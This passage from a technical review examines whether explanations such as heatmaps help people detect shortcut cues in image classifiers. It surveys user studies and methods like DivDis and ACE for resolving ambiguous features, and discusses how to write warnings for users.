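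The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions. The model classified eight correctly but mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

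| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the cue only after seeing the explanations, and nobody had told them about snow. But the conditions were favourable because the ten photographs included an exception of each kind, whereas ten random photographs from our dog and cat dataset would have an 82 percent chance of containing no exceptions. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have thought of snow because someone asked them a second time. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

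Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the experiment with 242 people and added comparison groups. They tested whether people could predict the model's answers, rather than asking about trust. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without seeing any explanations.

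After the third round, people who had never seen an explanation predicted 62.9 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 84.1 percent for those who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps. Two other methods also helped reliably: covering one region at a time (78.1 percent) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture (78.0 percent). People shown a heatmap unrelated to the model scored 61.4 percent, so having something extra to look at does not explain the gains.

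This is better evidence that heatmaps can raise a suspicion, but these participants also had help, because the model was wrong on half of the photographs they saw. The green rule is wrong on 2 percent of our photographs, so a developer who looks at a random selection would see far fewer contradictions.

Colin and colleagues also tested heatmaps on a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped people predict its answers. The researchers suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Marking the background is enough when it is snow or grass, because the two look different. If the heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which property of the ears matters. Across all their experiments, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike.

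### Three measures for planted cues

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations expose a shortcut when the person has no idea what the cue might be. They used the X-ray and dog-breed networks they had already sorted by spurious score, which included faulty networks that relied on a planted tag, stripes or background blur, and sound networks that relied on none of these.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The values below are for the hand X-rays and cover four heatmap methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network).

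| Measure | What it compares | Desirable value | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | A faulty network's heatmap of an image with the cue, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue | high | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Unknown cue | Heatmaps from a faulty and a sound network, for images without the cue | low | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm | Heatmaps from a faulty and a sound network, for images with the cue | low | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

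The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a tag if the developer knows to look for it, but they fail for the blur even then. In the last row, the heatmaps of sound networks resemble those of faulty ones because they also mark the tag to some extent. Their similarity to the ideal heatmap for the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, although these networks did not use the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound network relies on it.

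Guided backpropagation scored highest on the known tag but also produced the most false alarms. Earlier work had shown that methods of its type hardly depend on a network's later layers, which may be why its heatmaps differ so little between faulty and sound networks.

The values for the unknown cue are harder to interpret. For the other three methods they are between 0.35 and 0.39 with the tag, which is only weak similarity. So the heatmaps differed between faulty and sound networks, even on images without the tag. But a developer normally has one network and no sound one for comparison. Two sound networks might also produce different heatmaps, and without knowing how much those differ, the developer can't tell whether 0.37 indicates a fault.

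### Why the picture has to contain the cue

In the photograph with four regions, grass added 6 points to the "dog" score and the dog added 2. If the same dog is on a sofa instead, the score falls to 2, all of it from the dog, and a perfectly accurate heatmap marks only the dog. A network that had never learned to use grass would produce the same heatmap.

The heatmap is correct in both cases, since it explains one answer for one image, and grass did not contribute to this answer. A better heatmap method would therefore not help. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class associated with that cue. To test for grass in our dataset, an auditor could use almost any training photograph of a dog. An auditor who has only photographs from a veterinary practice could look at thousands of heatmaps without seeing grass highlighted.

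Concept tests have a similar limitation. When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not tell faulty networks from sound ones by their scores. However, TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

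A third type of explanation lists the training images that most influenced an answer. When the test image had a tag, more of the top training images had one too for a faulty network than for a normal one. But to discover the shortcut this way, someone has to choose a test image with a tag and notice that the training images share it. A common quality check for such lists measures the share of top images that belong to the right class. This share was higher for faulty networks, so the check could give a developer false confidence.

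The researchers also considered ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and tests these as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants were told about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

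| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who didn't know about the cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Their median rating dropped from 4 to 3 with heatmaps or TCAV, which suggests some unease, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among people who knew about the cues, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty model. This may be because TCAV scores each concept separately, so someone who has heard of a cue can look up its score.

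Such a rating only indirectly measures whether someone found the shortcut. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may also have noticed the cue but given a high rating because they didn't mind it. A low rating, in turn, doesn't show that someone identified the right cue.

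### A reply: the information may be there

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that the three measures can't show which type of explanation works best, because they use different units for heatmaps, concepts and influential images. It also shows that the measures can fail to expose a useless method. In its test, heatmaps of pure noise still scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, against 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

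That second figure needs careful interpretation, because Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity of almost zero between two random images using the same type of measure. The result probably depends a lot on how one scales the heatmaps, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between studies.

Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier. It receives one explanation at a time and has to decide whether it came from a faulty or a sound network:

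Explainer Divergence Score = share of explanations that the second classifier assigns to the right kind of network

For all three types of explanation, a score of 50 percent means that the explanation revealed nothing useful. In the check with pure noise, all three scored between 49 and 52 percent.

The images were simple drawings of shapes (dSprites) or computer-generated scenes with a solid object (3dshapes). The planted cue was a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks that differed in their starting values. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

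| Images and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score is above 50 percent. Most surprisingly, for 3dshapes, the second classifier correctly judged at least 98 percent of the heatmaps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could use. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about shortcuts, often in a form that people can't perceive.

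This is consistent with the example of the dog on the sofa, which had only four regions and exact scores. In a real network, training on a planted cue changes thousands of weights, which can leave small traces in every heatmap.

The finding is less useful to a developer than the paper's subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation", suggests. The second classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all relied on the same cue it was later tested on. The cue was therefore unknown only in the sense that nobody described it. To detect reliance on grass this way, a developer would have to train dozens of networks that use grass and dozens that don't, so they would already have to suspect it. A second classifier that had learned from many different cues and could recognise a new one would detect unknown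 shortcuts, but this experiment did not test one.

### Explanations against a plain set of pictures

Researchers should also compare explanations with what people can work out from the model's answers alone. Sixt and colleagues did this with drawings of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also linked to the species. By changing one property at a time, they confirmed that the network used both and that background and posture had no consistent effect.

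Each of 240 people was randomly assigned to one of three displays. The first was a plain grid of 50 images, sorted by how strongly the network favoured one animal. The second showed counterfactual images, in which the animal changed gradually until the network's answer switched. The third showed concepts that a program had found inside the network, with the matching regions highlighted. Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the network. After exclusions, 192 participants remained.

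| Property | Did the network use it? | Correct with the plain grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes, as intended | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

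Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain grid. They did help people find the colour cue, which was hard to see in the grid because it was strongest for animals with ambiguous legs. But they also caused false alarms. The background changed slightly in the counterfactual images, about a tenth as much as the colour. Of the 21 people who said they noticed this, 12 concluded that the network used the background.

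Accuracy with the concepts was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same region of the image, so highlighting the animal could not distinguish between them. People also expected the explanations to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time.

Across all three displays, many participants looked for a rule without exceptions. One participant rejected colour because there were both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour cue. With our dataset, someone who sees one cat on grass with the correct label might easily make the same mistake and conclude that grass can't matter, although a network can memorise that photograph and still rely on grass for new ones.

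This study gave people a list of five properties to judge, so it did not test whether they would have thought of colour themselves. But it does show that a grid of pictures sorted by the model's output is a strong competitor. An auditor can make one with almost no effort and without access to the network's internals.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen studied a related task, in which 320 lay people judged whether a classifier's answer was right. Some pictures were ordinary, and others had been altered to fool the network. Everyone saw the predicted label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation.

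| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures from the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The fourth row is a control, because its heatmap comes from a separate program and contains no information about the classifier. On ImageNet, people did about as well with it as with the real heatmaps, and similar training pictures helped them more. On dog breeds, which few participants could tell apart, both the similar pictures and the extremal perturbation heatmaps made people less accurate. In a follow-up on ImageNet, six experts who saw similar pictures averaged 76.7 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

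Nguyen and colleagues planted no shortcuts, and judging one answer is a different task from finding a shortcut. But similar training pictures could help users find the shortcut in our example. If the network labels a dog on a sofa "cat", the three closest cat photographs will probably show cats on sofas, and a user would see a different animal on similar furniture.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Chen and Talwalkar describe such a case outside image classification, in which people matched scientific papers to reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw no highlights.

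### Newer explanations, and what newer studies ask

Some recent user studies don't test whether explanations reveal unsuspected cues. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heatmaps from three versions of a network on whether each gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A high trust rating is a good result only if the network is reliable. In the husky experiment, the explanations were useful because they lowered people's trust in the classifier.

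*DEXTER* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images of what a classifier responds to and adds written explanations. In one robust network, none of the five most important features for the class "dog sled" included a sled. In a study with 100 people, participants preferred DEXTER's images for features such as context and an earlier method's images for shape, texture and colour. These preferences do not show whether someone who saw the images would have realised that the sled was missing.

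In the user study of *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants looked for spurious cues by reviewing the concepts used by two interpretable classifiers and marking any that seemed irrelevant. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow, and the researchers had added possible spurious concepts to one classifier's list. The study is a realistic test of whether people can sort a list of candidates, but it can't show whether they would have suspected anything without the instructions.

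Grouping heatmaps automatically has not solved the problem either. Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy, which takes this approach, performs poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. However, apart from labelling by hand, they know of no broadly suitable alternative for identifying which images contain a cue.

### Confirming a suspicion and raising one

The evidence supports using explanations to confirm a suspected shortcut if the cue is visible, it appears in the picture being explained, and the explanation is for the class associated with it. Even then, the developer needs to compare the result with that of a network that doesn't use the shortcut, or with that of an edited picture, because explanations also highlight a prominent tag in networks that ignore it. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) likewise found that explanations pointed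 to bias in relatively unbiased models.

The evidence that explanations can raise a suspicion is weaker. They led people to suspect snow, where the cue was large and the pictures included the model's mistakes, and LRP heatmaps revealed the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Explanations did not reliably expose the planted cues. Nothing in these studies suggests that the usual heatmaps would alert anyone to a blur, a colour cast or a compression trace.

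When developers do suspect a shortcut, they will often be wrong. Suppose a developer judges 20 properties of the dog and cat photographs, and the network uses two of them. We can estimate the results by using Sixt and colleagues' figures for colour as the chance of spotting a real cue, and their average for background and posture as the chance of a false alarm. With counterfactuals, the developer would flag an average of 1.6 real cues and 4.5 false ones, compared with 1.2 and 3.0 with the plain grid. Only about a quarter of the flagged properties would be real cues in either case, so each one needs a test with edited pictures before it goes into a warning.

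The developer can make people more likely to notice a shortcut by choosing the pictures well. Ten random dog photographs will nearly all show dogs on lawns, correctly classified. A grid that also includes dogs indoors, cats on grass and every known mistake gives people the kind of contrast that the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had, and the developer can add heatmaps to the same grid. If the data contains no such exceptions, the developer has to photograph some or ask someone who knows what the classifier was meant to recognise.

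## Asking the user which feature was meant

Suppose the photographer had been more consistent, so that all 500 dogs are on grass and all 500 cats are indoors. The labels then leave two kinds of picture open, and at least four rules fit all 1,000 photographs:

| Rule for "dog" | Dog indoors | Cat on grass |
|---|---|---|
| The animal is a dog | dog | cat |
| The background is green | cat | dog |
| Either of these | dog | dog |
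| Both of these | cat | cat |

All four rules are 100 percent accurate on the training photographs and on any held-out photographs from the same source. Grass and the animal each carry 1 bit of information about the label. Since the four rules give the same outputs, anything a developer calculates from outputs and labels will be the same for all of them. A heatmap may show that a network uses the grass, but it can't show whether anyone wanted the network to use it.

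Information about which feature was meant has to come from a person or from further data. The word "dog" would be enough to tell a person, but an ordinary training procedure receives only a 0 or a 1. The developer knows what the word means but may not realize that the network could have learned something else, so the first step is to notice that there is a question to ask.

### Noticing the ambiguity

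*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses the story of the tank detector. A person looking at the photographs might see that the labels could stand for tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and ask which was meant.

Many learning programs ask the user to label borderline cases, which is different from asking which feature was meant. A program that had learned to identify tanks by brightness might show the user random pixels at medium brightness. The user would answer "not a tank", and the program would raise the brightness it requires for a tank. In our example, the program could use questions about half-green pictures to determine how much lawn a dog photograph needs without ever asking whether the lawn matters.

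One suggestion in the article is to block the concept a program has already learned and see whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same labels.

### Two heads and a few questions

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method, DivDis, that learns both concepts at once. It needs a second set of photographs, without labels, in which the animal and the background don't always go together. The network has a shared body and two heads, which are small final layers that each give their own answer. The method works like this:

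1. Both heads learn to give the correct label for the labelled photographs.
2. At the same time, training makes their answers on the unlabelled photographs as independent of each other as possible.
3. A person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets more of them right.

The first two steps minimise a single loss:

loss = Σ<sub>i</sub> cross-entropy(head i) + λ<sub>1</sub> × Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> MI(head i, head j) + λ<sub>2</sub> × Σ<sub>i</sub> KL(answers of head i ‖ expected answers)

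The first term uses the labelled photographs and the other two use the unlabelled ones. MI is the mutual information between the two heads' answers, and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set how much each term counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a head's overall proportions of "dog" and "cat" answers are from those the developer expects.

Rewarding disagreement alone would be a mistake, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the green rule would still depend entirely on green. Penalising mutual information discourages this pair of heads as much as two identical ones, because in both cases each head's answer determines the other's.

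Suppose there are 400 unlabelled photographs, 100 from each group. Head 1 follows the background and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 indoors. Head 2 starts out the same. The table shows what happens to the mutual information if head 2 changes its answer for dogs indoors, and makes the opposite change for cats on grass:

| Head 2's probability of "dog" for a dog indoors | Difference from head 1 | Mutual information |
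|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 bits |

Training can lower the total loss by turning head 2 into a dog detector. The loss on the labelled photographs stays the same, since none of them shows a dog indoors or a cat on grass. Changing head 2's answers for dogs on grass would also reduce the mutual information, but it would raise the loss on the labelled photographs.

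The last term penalizes a head that assigns the same label to almost every photograph. If the developer expects equal numbers of dogs and cats, it also penalizes the "either" rule, which would label 300 of the 400 photographs "dog", and the "both" rule, which would label only 100 "dog".

In the third step, the program sorts the photographs by the difference between the heads' outputs. A dog on a sofa scores 0.8 and a dog on grass scores 0, so the program asks the user about the dog on the sofa. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 questions, although a single question was enough in one experiment. Asking about random photographs is less efficient. If one in ten unlabelled photographs breaks the link, there is a 19 percent chance that 16 random ones will all follow it.

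The developer can also compare the two heads' heatmaps for a labelled photograph. In a test with digits stacked on photographs of vehicles, one head's heatmap marked the digit and the other's marked the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could choose between the heads without labelling anything.

### Results with a perfect link

Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the training data of several benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the spurious cue in brackets.

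| Method | Waterbirds | Faces: open mouth (lipstick) | Faces: "attractive" (smile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 61.3% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 68.5% |

JTT and Group DRO are correction methods that give more weight to difficult images or groups. They can't do this when the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut, and they did not use the unlabelled images, so their comparison with DivDis is uneven. Two fairer comparisons also favoured DivDis. With four labels from the new data, it did better than two methods that trained on 128. Using labels to choose between two ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of only 36.0 percent, so the improvement from DivDis depends on making the heads differ.

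The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of whom already had a drain in their chest. For patients without a drain, the chance that the network ranked a diseased lung above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Concept extrapolation and HappyFaces

Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues at the company Aligned AI use the term "concept extrapolation" for their work on this problem. They aim to build a classifier that still follows the intended concept on new data, where concepts that coincided in the labelled data no longer coincide.

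Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank story with a real classifier in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They trained it on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it failed on pictures without this bias. Their algorithm then found a second rule that also fitted the labels. The two pictures on which the rules disagreed most were enough to show a person that the first rule used brightness and the second used tanks. The post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain the algorithm, so it demonstrates the idea rather than testing it.

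The group's HappyFaces dataset allows a proper comparison. Every labelled picture shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written on it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". In some unlabelled pictures the face and word conflict, and the share of such pictures is called the mix rate. An algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* scores their average accuracy over all four combinations of face and word. Two classifiers that both read the word would get 100 percent for the word and 50 percent for the expression, an average of 75 percent, so only scores above that mean much.

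DivDis did best when about half of the unlabelled pictures had conflicting features. Aligned AI's own method reportedly scored 0.92 on the benchmark when only 10 percent did.

### When exceptions are rare

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) explain in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* why DivDis depends on the mix rate. In a set of 1,000 unlabelled photographs, with 450 in each majority group and 50 in each minority group, a head that detects green perfectly and a head that detects dogs perfectly disagree only on the 100 minority photographs. Their answers therefore have 0.53 bits of mutual information, which DivDis penalises even though both heads are correct. To bring the mutual information to zero, the heads would have to disagree on about 500 photographs, at least 400 of them from the majority groups.

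ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, asks for disagreement only where it is most plausible. (The group had already applied ACE to a game-playing agent, as Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe.) The developer sets a minimum mix rate, say 10 percent. At each step, the program picks the 50 photographs that best fit "head 1 says cat, head 2 says dog" and the 50 that best fit the reverse. It then minimises

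loss on the first 50 = average of (−log p<sub>1</sub>(cat) − log p<sub>2</sub>(dog))

and the mirror image of this for the other 50.

Suppose that early in training head 1 gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 for a dog on a sofa, and head 2 gives it 0.2. The fit is p<sub>1</sub>(cat) × p<sub>2</sub>(dog) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. For a dog on grass, where both heads give "dog" 0.9, the fit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The program therefore picks the dog on the sofa, even though both heads still favour "cat". Training then pushes head 2 towards "dog" for that photograph and does not push the heads to disagree on the ordinary ones.

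Daniels and colleagues tested this on six datasets with a perfect link between label and cue. With a minimum of 10 percent, ACE did better than the other methods when the true mix rate was 10 percent. With a minimum of 50 percent, it did best at rates of 50 percent and above, but poorly below that. So the developer still has to guess how many exceptions there are. The researchers suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest that doesn't noticeably worsen the validation loss, but they admit that their threshold for this was ad hoc and that they chose it knowing the test results.

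On the standard version of Waterbirds, whose training set includes some exceptions to the shortcut, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 70.9 percent and DivDis's was 67.7 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. But ACE's background head was right 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for DivDis's. Someone who has to tell others what the shortcut is would benefit more from the more accurate background head than from the difference in worst-group accuracy.

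### Finding pictures that break the link

If the unlabelled photographs come from the same parks and living rooms as the training data, there are no examples on which the heads can disagree. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) paired digits with vehicles and varied the share of pairs that broke the usual link between the two. DivDis did best when half of the pairs broke the link, while the method of *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains models one after another to disagree on new data, did best when all of them did. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

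Photographs from actual use are an obvious source, but they also need variety. The veterinary practice photographs every animal indoors, so the green head outputs "cat" each time. A constant output has no mutual information with any other output, so the mutual-information term would not push the second head towards relying on the animal. The developer would need to add some pictures taken on grass.

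*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) presents a method that needs no separate set of images. It finds hard images in the training data and makes several models disagree on them, so it is practical for datasets as large as ImageNet. In our dataset, the hard images might include dogs at the edge of a lawn but never a dog on a sofa, so it is doubtful how much the method would help.

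Another option is to add generated images to the training data. *SAGE* (2026) does this and, with the same real images used to retrain the last layer, raises worst-group accuracy by 18.5 points on a set of celebrity faces and 7.9 on MetaShift, but by only 0.6 on Waterbirds. All three benchmarks contain some real images that break the link between the shortcut and the label. If there were none, a developer could ask an image generator for dogs on sofas, but only after suspecting that the classifier relies on the background. Unlabelled photographs can reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

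### Heads that differ in a useless way

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can disagree because of unrelated features while doing well on the labelled data. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs come from a new phone that leaves recognisable traces in the pixels, and half of the photographs in each group were taken in daylight. Head 2 could use the traces to tell the new photographs from the old, answering "dog" for dogs in the old ones and for daylight in the new ones. Its answers would be correct on the labelled data, and on the unlabelled data they would be independent of head 1's and evenly split between "dog" and "cat". DivDis would give this head the same loss as one that recognised dogs in both sets.

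Adding more heads doesn't guarantee a useful one. Benoit and colleagues proved that for any N new pictures, there can be 2N − 1 rules that are each right on at most half of the pictures and agree with each other on at most half. The rules a network finds in practice also depend on its design. In one of their experiments with the *Agree to Disagree* method, a plain feed-forward network scored 89 percent and a ResNet-18 scored 57 percent. When the researchers changed only the unlabelled pictures, the feed-forward network scored 55 percent and the ResNet-18 scored 77 percent.

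If the person answers enough questions, the answers can show that neither head is useful. One question can't show this, because with two classes one head is always right when the two disagree. If neither head has anything to do with the animal, the better one will still get at least 8 of 16 disputed pictures right. It has an 8 percent chance of getting 12 or more right, but only a 0.4 percent chance of getting 14 or more. A developer should therefore keep a head only if it gets nearly all of the disputed pictures right, and otherwise look for different pictures or try another network.

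### More features than heads

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. For each of the four images, they then measured how accurately the best head classified collages by that image alone. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Image in the collage | Upper bound | Two heads | Four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
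| House number | 89.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Small photograph | 68.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

Four heads did better than two, but the hardest feature stayed close to chance. If that is the intended feature, the user will have to choose between several shortcuts. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement beyond two heads. With one pretrained network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without exceptions was 49 percent with two heads and 48 percent with five, even though the researchers always picked the best head. Later work has not settled whether more heads help. The experiments with ACE used two heads, and the number of ways the heads can disagree grows from 2 with two heads to 30 with five.

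Several cues can also end up in the same head. If every lawn in the unlabelled photographs is green, a head can respond to the colour, the grass texture and the daylight all at once. A person shown a dog on a sofa can still choose the other head, and that settles what the classifier should recognise. The developer still needs photographs of brown lawns and green rooms to find out which of these cues caused the first head's errors.

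## Designing the warning that a user sees

If the edited photographs show that a network relies on green backgrounds, its users need a warning that explains what goes wrong, how often, and what they can do about it. Sending them a heatmap is not enough, because explanations alone often fail to alert people to a shortcut.

### What the warning contains

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives three rules for such warnings, based on earlier studies. A warning should help people decide whether to override the model and what to answer instead. It should be short and easy to remember. It should cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

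For the green model, a warning could read:

> The label "dog" may be wrong. This model often mistakes cats for dogs when the background is green, including green walls and carpets. Testers replaced the background in 500 indoor photos of cats with a green lawn, and the model changed its answer from "cat" to "dog" for 430 of them. When they used a different living room instead, it changed its answer for only 20. Please look at the animal yourself.

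Next to the text, the user would see one of these cats three times: in a living room (labelled "cat"), on a green lawn ("dog") and on the same lawn recoloured brown ("cat").

| What the user needs to know | Warning | Bare heatmap of a dog on a lawn |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | Green backgrounds | A bright area over the lawn, which could mean colour, texture or light |
| The class it pushes towards | "Dog" | "Dog", but only for this photograph |
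| The size of the effect | 430 of 500 answers changed, against 20 in the control | Not shown |
| Examples | The same cat with and without the cue | One photograph |
| What to do next | Look at the animal | Not shown |

The paired examples matter because ordinary photographs can hide a shortcut. In Google PAIR's essay, the network that identifies cats by their watermark does about as well as a sound network on the first 50 photographs, and the difference shows only on photographs of cats without a watermark.

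The advice in a warning needs as much care as the evidence. A doctor can safely remove a ruler from a picture of a skin lesion, but telling users to photograph an animal again without the green may not help. A model that relies on green to recognize dogs may label a dog "cat" once the green is gone. Until the developer has tested the model on dogs moved indoors, the warning can safely advise users only to look at the animal themselves.

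A medical warning would have the same parts. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that names concepts in skin-lesion images. It produced names such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being told about the coloured patches. The researchers then inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had classified correctly, and the classifier misclassified 74.9 percent of them. A doctor can understand that figure without knowing how the classifier works.

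### Do people make better decisions with such notices?

Cabrera and colleagues tested short notices on 225 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus notices. The AI was simulated so the researchers could set its accuracy. It was right on 95 percent of 20 ordinary items, 40 percent of one group of five difficult items and 20 percent of another group of five. The notices appeared on the ten difficult items and stated the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

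For reviews and birds, people with both the AI and the notices were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while people with only the AI were not. However, the two groups with the AI did not differ significantly from each other. For satellite images, neither the AI nor the notices made a significant difference overall, probably because people were already about 90 percent accurate without help.

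The notices clearly helped people correct the AI's mistakes in only one of the six difficult groups, a pair of woodpecker species. From the reviews, people learned that the AI was probably wrong, but they apparently couldn't tell whether to override it. "Look at the animal yourself" works for dogs and cats because anyone can do it. For a skin lesion, the advice would have to name a further test or someone who can judge the lesion.

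### Reviewing the whole model before release

Before release, a developer or auditor can look at many pictures and try out several descriptions of what goes wrong. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page for this. It shows validation pictures from one class at a time, with those classified correctly on the left and the mistakes on the right. The reviewer looks for a difference between the two groups and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

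For the dogs in our dataset, the left side would show lawns and the right side living rooms, so a reviewer might type "sofa". CLIP then measures how well each picture matches the phrase, and the program looks for the similarity threshold that best separates the mistakes from the correct answers:

error score = 2 × (balanced accuracy − 0.5)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of mistakes that match the phrase and the share of correct answers that don't. Suppose "sofa" matches 8 of the green rule's 10 mistakes on dogs and 49 of its 490 correct answers. The balanced accuracy is (80 + 90) / 2, or 85 percent, so the error score is 0.7. A perfect phrase would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

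The page also shows which pictures matched. If the score is low because CLIP missed half the sofas, the reviewer can try "couch" or "indoors". If CLIP found them all and the score is still low, the reviewer's idea was wrong.

The score is unreliable when there are few mistakes. A random 200 of our photographs would include about two indoor dogs. There is a 9 percent chance that both would be among the 30 percent of dog pictures that best match an unrelated phrase, which would give that phrase a score of at least 0.7. Someone who tried ten unrelated phrases would have about a 61 percent chance of getting such a score at least once.

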